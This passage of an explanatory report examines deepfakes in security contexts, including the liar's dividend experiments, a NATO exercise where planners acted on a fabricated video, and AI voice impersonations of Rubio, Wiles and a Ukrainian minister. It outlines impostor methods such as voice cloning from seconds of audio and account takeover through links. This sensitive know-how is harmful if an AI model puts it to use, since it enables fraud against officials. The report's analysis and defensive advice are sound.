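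Mohamed warns against reading too much into the comments. She had to infer from them whether people believed the recordings, because nobody asked the commenters directly. People who comment may be more political than those who only watch, and X's algorithm may have shown each post mainly to people with certain views. The label "distrusting" also covered anyone who rejected Gould's caption, including those who believed the audio. The 82.1 percent is therefore a poor measure of how many people recognised the fake.

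She mainly concludes that people judged both recordings largely by their politics and by who had posted them. The comments support this conclusion, which suggests that a better fake from a more trusted account would have fooled more people.

### Does it pay to call a real video fake?

The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the largest experiments on the liar's dividend, five studies with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw a text or video report of a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive. Some then read an invented response claiming that the story was false. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

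Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence, a modest but useful gain. In the first study, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent.

Video was much harder to deny. In February 2021, neither blaming opponents nor appealing to general uncertainty helped a politician whom participants had watched making the remark. In a November 2022 repeat of the study, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to general uncertainty again did nothing. The repeat took place just after the midterm elections, when people may have been readier to side with their party.

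A smaller experiment found a clear effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation of drunkenness. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or falsely claimed that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. Participants who read the lie were also more likely to think somebody had manipulated the video.

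The comparison with an apology probably exaggerates the benefit of lying, because a politician who apologises for being drunk has confirmed the allegation. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. In their analysis, belief that the video was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the difference. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that, in response to a written report, claiming misinformation did not work significantly better than a plain denial, so some of the "dividend" may be what liars have always gained from denying things.

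None of these experiments involved an army. An army that denies real footage of its own defeat would be addressing a public that already distrusts the enemy. Its denial would be closest to the version that blames opponents, the only one that worked against video in the American studies. The experiments are also old for this subject. The German one took place in early 2024, before the release of Sora 2, and a false denial may sound more plausible now.

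### How much is a video worth?

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why common fakes weaken real videos. Suppose a video appears in which a general orders his troops to withdraw:

P(real order | video) = P(video | real order) × P(real order) ÷ P(video)

P(video) is the overall chance that such a video appears, whether or not the order is real. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true ones. Before seeing the video, a soldier thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the general would give such an order. If the general gave it, a video of it would appear 90 percent of the time, and if he did not, a fake would appear 2 percent of the time.

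In 1,000 such situations, 10 orders would be real, and 9 of those would produce a video. The other 990 situations would produce about 20 fakes, so 9 of about 29 videos, or 31 percent, would be real. If fakes appeared in 20 percent of those 990 situations, there would be 198 of them, and only 9 of 207 videos, or about 4 percent, would be real. The soldier would then have much less reason to believe a real video, even though the video itself had not changed.

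The higher rate of fakes matters far less when the message is expected. If the soldier already thought a withdrawal 90 percent likely, the video would still raise that to about 98 percent. Fakes therefore do the most damage to true but unexpected messages, such as news of a sudden ceasefire.

The rule also helps explain why Netanyahu's videos failed to persuade some people. Someone who was sure that Israel would release a convincing fake if Netanyahu were dead would expect to see a video either way, so the video could not change their mind. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told Chowdhury that he asks for stronger proof that a video is fake when it comes from a government's official account than when it is a random TikTok clip.

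*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same rule to measure the liar's dividend as the probability viewers would assign, given what they know, to a genuine recording being fake. In the example, this probability is 69 percent when fakes are rare and 96 percent when they are common. Cryptographic signatures, such as those in C2PA metadata, could reduce it to nearly zero for signed videos if nobody can forge the signatures.

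But signatures would make genuine unsigned videos harder to believe. If the army signed nine out of ten real orders, an unsigned video would have only about a 4 percent chance of being real, even with fakes at the lower rate. That would help people reject false orders, but it would also cast doubt on a soldier's video of a war crime filmed on an ordinary phone, because, as Alimardani points out, most phones don't sign pictures when they take them.

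## Can a fake mislead people who make security decisions?

Impostors using synthetic media have briefly fooled some officials, and in a NATO experiment military planners reportedly ordered an attack because of a fabricated news video. No deepfake is publicly known to have changed an opposing state's military decision. But there is some real-world evidence of the danger, because a hoax phone call in 2008, made without AI, led Pakistan to put its air force on alert.

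### The planners who ordered an attack

In late 2025, Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection tools, supported an experiment by two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the NATO Communications and Information Agency. The only detailed account is *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by Rauschenbach, who heads the company's public sector business.

The participants were experienced operational planners, who work out how to turn a government's aims into a military campaign. They received detailed, verified reports that a fictional region posed no imminent threat. They also had trusted analytical tools, which the company calls "good AI", and "bad AI", meaning hostile analytical tools and deepfakes that Reality Defender had made. According to Rauschenbach, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated video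 and ordered military action because of it.

Rauschenbach does not say how many planners took part, how many of them wanted to act, how long they had or what the video showed. The number of decisions matters as much as the number of people, because if a dozen officers worked as one staff and reached one decision together, the experiment produced a single result.

Rauschenbach mentions no control group either. Some planners could have received the same reports without the video, and others could have read the same false news as text. Without those comparisons, nobody can tell whether the video persuaded the planners or they would have acted anyway. The text group matters because Americans in an earlier experiment believed an invented political scandal about as readily in writing as on video. The hostile analytical tools further complicate the question because they may have given planners a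 second reason to believe the video.

The setting may have encouraged action too. Officers in an exercise expect something to happen, and nobody dies if they are wrong. Some may have assumed the organisers were using the news video to start the next phase. If the video arrived after the calm reports, they could also have reasonably thought the reports were out of date.

NATO has published very little about the experiment. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *GLOW 2025* (2025) describes a September event in Portugal with 150 participants from 13 countries. One of its four main experiments, "Cognitive Impact of Artificial Intelligence", examined how AI influences the decisions of operators and commanders. Three companies, from France, Britain and the United States, took part with eight supporting experts. This was probably the same experiment, since Reality Defender is American, but NATO named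 no company and gave no result. The eight experts may not be the planners whom Reality Defender tested.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) and NCIA's *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025) report on the closing event, held in Istanbul a month later. They cover drones, secure communications and cyber defence but not deepfakes. The command's review of the programme, *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026), also omits the experiment, though it lists cognitive warfare (attacks on how people think and decide) among the topics for 2026. NATO may consider the result too sensitive or too minor to publish.

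Retellings of the experiment went beyond Rauschenbach's account. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* concluded that experienced planners are no better than anyone else at detecting deepfakes, but Rauschenbach describes no comparison with other people. The trade site also wrote that the planners' task was to tell good AI from bad, whereas Rauschenbach writes only that they faced both. If that had been their task, the result would be more alarming, because they would have been on their guard.

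Rauschenbach concludes that armies need automated detection at every level of command. The company's account does not mention any planner using a detector, so the experiment gives no evidence that one would have helped. The experiment makes it plausible that trained officers under time pressure can act on a fabricated video even when they have accurate reports, but it can't show how often they would.

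In June 2026 the Washington think tank FDD (2026) reported on a later exercise, run by a joint NATO-Ukraine training centre, that tested a much broader attack. Ukrainian specialists played a fictional aggressor that caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure in an invented country, and ran AI-generated social media campaigns to undermine trust in its government. The NATO teams won narrowly, protecting critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios. Because the attacks happened at the same time, the score does not show how much the AI campaigns contributed. The campaigns also targeted the public rather than commanders.

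### Senator Cardin's video call

According to The Kyiv Independent's *'Deepfake' caller posing as Ukraine's ex-foreign minister talks to US Senator*, someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister, emailed the office of Ben Cardin on 19 September 2024 and asked to talk on Zoom. Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, accepted. The man on the screen looked and sounded like Kuleba.

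A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024) said Cardin grew suspicious when the caller asked about the coming American election, which was out of character. The caller also asked whether Cardin supported providing long-range missiles for the war. Cardin ended the call, and the State Department told him it had been a deepfake, according to GZERO Media's *Ben Cardin’s deepfake debacle*.

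In his statement, Cardin said it became clear "immediately" that the caller was an impostor. His aides' account suggests it took a few questions, so the fake worked for at least part of the conversation. Cardin was probably harder to fool than many possible targets, because Kuleba had dealt with American lawmakers since 2022 and many of them knew his mannerisms.

The caller seems to have wanted Cardin's opinions, either as information or as a recording that could embarrass him. Kuleba said he was 99 percent sure that "Russian pranksters" were responsible. Intelligence sources suspected Russia, China or Iran, according to Fox 5 DC's *Maryland Sen. Cardin targeted in deepfake Zoom call*, but the US often suspects these countries, and the sources did not single one out.

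Hoaxers had been impersonating politicians on video calls for some time. Earlier in 2024 Britain's foreign secretary, David Cameron, disclosed that he had spoken on video to someone pretending to be Petro Poroshenko, a former Ukrainian president. Several European mayors had taken video calls from someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv. Neither hoax necessarily involved AI.

### The voices of Wiles and Rubio

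In the spring of 2025, someone obtained the contacts in the personal phone of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. AP's *US government is investigating messages impersonating Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles* reported that senators, governors and business leaders then received texts and calls in her name. Some heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated.

The impostor asked a lawmaker for a list of people whom Trump might pardon and asked someone for a cash transfer, according to The Daily Beast. Some recipients at first took the texts for official requests. Others noticed faulty grammar, a more formal tone than Wiles usually uses, or a phone number that wasn't hers. FBI officials told the White House that they did not believe a foreign nation was involved, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Legal Insurrection's *FBI Investigating Scheme to Impersonate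 Trump’s Chief of Staff* (2025).

In mid-June an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor. The sender's display name looked like a State Department email address but was not a working one, according to Security Management's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice*. At least two targets received voicemails, and at least one received a text inviting them to continue on Signal, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice deepfake of US Secretary of State triggers global security alert*.

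In a cable of 3 July, the State Department warned all embassies and consulates that an impostor posing as Marco Rubio probably wanted access to information or accounts. An official quoted in Lee (2025), *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The department has not explained how it found out about them. The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, a reprint of the Washington Post's article, reported that it was unclear whether any of the five people contacted had answered.

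Biometric Update took a much graver view. It argued that the attempt's sophistication pointed to a strategic effort to get into diplomatic channels, and cited unnamed counterintelligence sources who thought the impersonator's access to the ministers' private contact details implied a deeper breach. The first point is weak because cloning Rubio's voice was easy. Hany Farid told the Washington Post that it takes 15 to 20 seconds of audio and a click to confirm that you have permission. The second is more reasonable, though the Wiles case shows that one stolen contact list can supply many private numbers.

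Farid added that voicemails work particularly well because they aren't interactive. Cardin's caller had to keep up a conversation and gave himself away, but someone leaving a voicemail can script it in advance and discard bad takes. The impostors in the Cardin and Wiles cases were exposed mostly by what they said and how they said it. A foreign minister who has met Rubio once would be much less likely to notice phrasing Rubio wouldn't use.

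Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at FDD, told Security Management that using AI to influence diplomacy was a dangerous escalation. The known messages to Rubio's contacts look more like attempts to steal accounts than to change policy. But a stolen account could be more useful than a cloned voice for influencing policy, since its messages would come from the owner's real number.

### The FBI's warnings

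The FBI first warned the public in May 2025 that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April. They used text messages and AI-generated voice messages to build trust, then sent a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another platform. The link could give them access to the victim's accounts, including contacts they could approach next.

The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (December 2025) dates the impersonation back to at least 2023. The impostors posed as White House officials, cabinet members, members of Congress and senior state officials, and also approached officials' relatives and acquaintances. They asked some targets about trade and security negotiations, and offered others a meeting with the president or a seat on a company's board. They also requested passport copies, money transfers and authentication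 codes that would let them copy a victim's contact list to their own device.

This mixture fits fraud better than an attempt to start a war. A criminal might discuss security policy only to sound like an official, but a foreign intelligence service might equally ask for money to look like a criminal. Authorities do not appear to have announced an arrest in the Wiles or Rubio case.

The FBI advises people to find the official's number independently and call it. It also recommends agreeing on a secret word with relatives and checking messages for small flaws. Checking for flaws is the weakest of these suggestions, since the bureau says a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Calling back works however good the clone is, as long as the target has a reliable number and the real official picks up.

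After the Wiles case, FBI agents briefed congressional staff on securing their phones. Senator Ron Wyden complained that the agents should have recommended stronger protections already built into most phones, according to Krebs on Security's *Senator Chides FBI for Weak Advice on Mobile Security* (2025).

### How a fake could escalate a crisis

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* lists legitimising a war among the uses of deepfakes that Byman and colleagues foresaw in 2023. Starting a war by accident would take a longer chain of events. Suppose two rivals have massed troops on a border, and one night a video shows one side's air force commander telling his pilots that they will strike at dawn.

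The video first has to reach someone with authority on the other side. Intelligence staffs habitually distrust clips from social media and would not normally pass one to a president without comment. In the NATO experiment, the organisers removed this obstacle by placing the video in the planners' information feed.

But a fake can get past the staff in other ways. Meier describes "information laundering", in which a story gains credibility as it moves from one outlet to the next. In 1983 a Soviet operation planted the claim in an Indian newspaper that the US Army had created AIDS in a laboratory, and the story took four years to reach a broadcast on the American network CBS. The fake admission that Pakistan had lost two jets went from social media to a major newspaper within a day. Leaders also read messages on their own phones, and Rubio's impostor wrote directly to ministers.

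For the fake to work, the government must also fail to expose it in time. Forensic analysis can take hours or be inconclusive, as it was with the video of Gabon's president. But the government mainly needs to know whether an attack is coming, and it can check that without determining whether the video is real. Preparing a large air strike involves radio traffic, refuelling and movement at bases, which satellites and other sensors may detect.

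In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had run a training scenario on a live system. Officers compared the screens with data directly from the satellites and radars, found no missiles and recognised the error within minutes, but fighters had already taken off.

Having several sources helps only if they are independent. If an allied intelligence service sees the same video and reports it as its own information, one fake looks like two confirmations. Something similar happened before the invasion of Iraq, when claims based on forged letters about uranium from Niger reached Washington through more than one channel. UN inspectors called the letters inauthentic less than two weeks before the war began. Meier imagines fake satellite images being mixed into an opponent's intelligence and leading to bad decisions.

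The leader then has to feel pressed to act. If the strike is due at dawn, waiting for certainty could mean losing aircraft on the ground. Research published by the Atlantic Council in March 2026, which covered military AI generally rather than deepfakes, warned that shorter timelines can impair decisions and called humans the most vulnerable part of the system. A leader is also easier to persuade with a fake of something they already think likely, for the same reason that unexpected genuine videos are hard to believe.

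Leaders can usually respond to a video without ignoring it or launching an attack. They can raise readiness, disperse aircraft or call the other side. Many public fakes create no pressure on leaders. In November 2024 a fake recording of Donald Trump threatening to arrest Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, drew millions of views, but neither government treated it as a diplomatic threat, according to the NATO Association of Canada. The two countries were allies, so a similar recording from a hostile neighbour during a border crisis would be a harder test of the sceptics' view.

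Finally, the other side has to react badly. Its commanders may see the first side's aircraft dispersing without knowing about the video, and conclude that their enemy is preparing to attack. They might then raise their own readiness, which would make the video seem true. This is the most dangerous step, because by then both governments are responding to real movements and exposing the fake may not be enough to calm them.

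A secure channel between the two sides is the best protection, because the accused side knows that the video is false and has good reason to say so quickly. The Indian and Pakistani armies have a hotline between their directors of military operations, which they used in May 2025 to arrange the ceasefire. A denial may not convince anyone, since a state about to attack would issue the same denial, but the accused side could support it with evidence, for instance by keeping its aircraft visibly on the ground.

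The sequence as a whole is unlikely because every part has to go wrong. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose one such fake in five reaches a leader, checks come too late in 30 percent of those cases, the leader takes a military step in 20 percent of what remains, and the other side answers in kind half the time:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006

That is six chances in a thousand. But the tension that makes a leader watch for bad news also leaves less time for checks and makes action more tempting. If a severe crisis doubled each of the first three figures, the risk would be eight times as high, at almost 5 percent. Repeated attempts also raise the risk, though officials would probably become warier after exposing the first few.

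Sceptics made a simpler case in 2020, at an online discussion held by NATO's strategic communications centre. According to Biometric Update's *NATO gets soothing message about deepfakes, but…*, they argued that such attacks had not happened, that detection would keep pace and that people would not be fooled. Such attacks have since happened, and the other two claims now look doubtful because detectors often raise false alarms and viewers easily miss fakes. The sceptics' better arguments are that governments have other sources of information and that most public fakes are easy to deny.

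Those arguments depend on the leader wanting to know the truth. A government that has already decided on war could use a fake as a pretext, as Germany used the staged attack on its own radio station in 1939. Better detection inside that government would not prevent this. Detection might still help allies and the public, but they would need outside experts to tell them that the evidence was false.

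### Has a fake ever changed a military decision?

The closest real case was a phone call that used no synthetic media. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still killing people in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, got through to Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Zardari's staff had bypassed some of the usual checks because of the crisis, and that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Mukherjee denied making the call, and foreign diplomats helped clear up the confusion. Dawn later reported that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison.

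The Mumbai hoax call reached President Zardari directly, the checks failed, and he took a military precaution that India could have misread. It went no further because India did not respond in kind. Zardari believed the call because an Indian threat was plausible that night. A voice clone would let more people attempt the same trick, including those who can't convincingly imitate a foreign minister.

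Written fakes have also provoked officials. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a fake online story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and there is no sign that either country moved forces.

Disinformation can also be meant to stop a state from acting. Krewson (2025) argues in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* that Russian disinformation after the 2013 chemical attack in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, helped stall American strikes on Syria. Krewson drew up NATO's cognitive warfare concept, so the example also supports her programme. The Ghouta case involved no deepfake, and the disinformation's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Britain's parliament had voted against joining the strikes, President Obama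 had asked Congress for approval, and Russia had offered a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

No fake of a soldier or commander from 2022 to 2026 is publicly known to have had as much effect as the Mumbai call. The Marcos audio was similar in content, a supposed order to act against China, but neither side appears to have moved a ship because of it. Composite footage may have misled Russian generals about their own front line, but the people deceiving them were in the same army.

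This absence is only moderate evidence that such fakes don't work on governments. The known cases come mostly from journalists and fact-checkers, who can see public posts but not military records. A private call becomes known only if the recipient recognises it as fake and reports it, or if someone leaks it, so the most successful calls are the least likely to be counted. Governments also hide their mistakes. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and the public did not learn of it until the 1990s. A government that moved troops because of a deepfake in 2025 might keep that secret for just as long.
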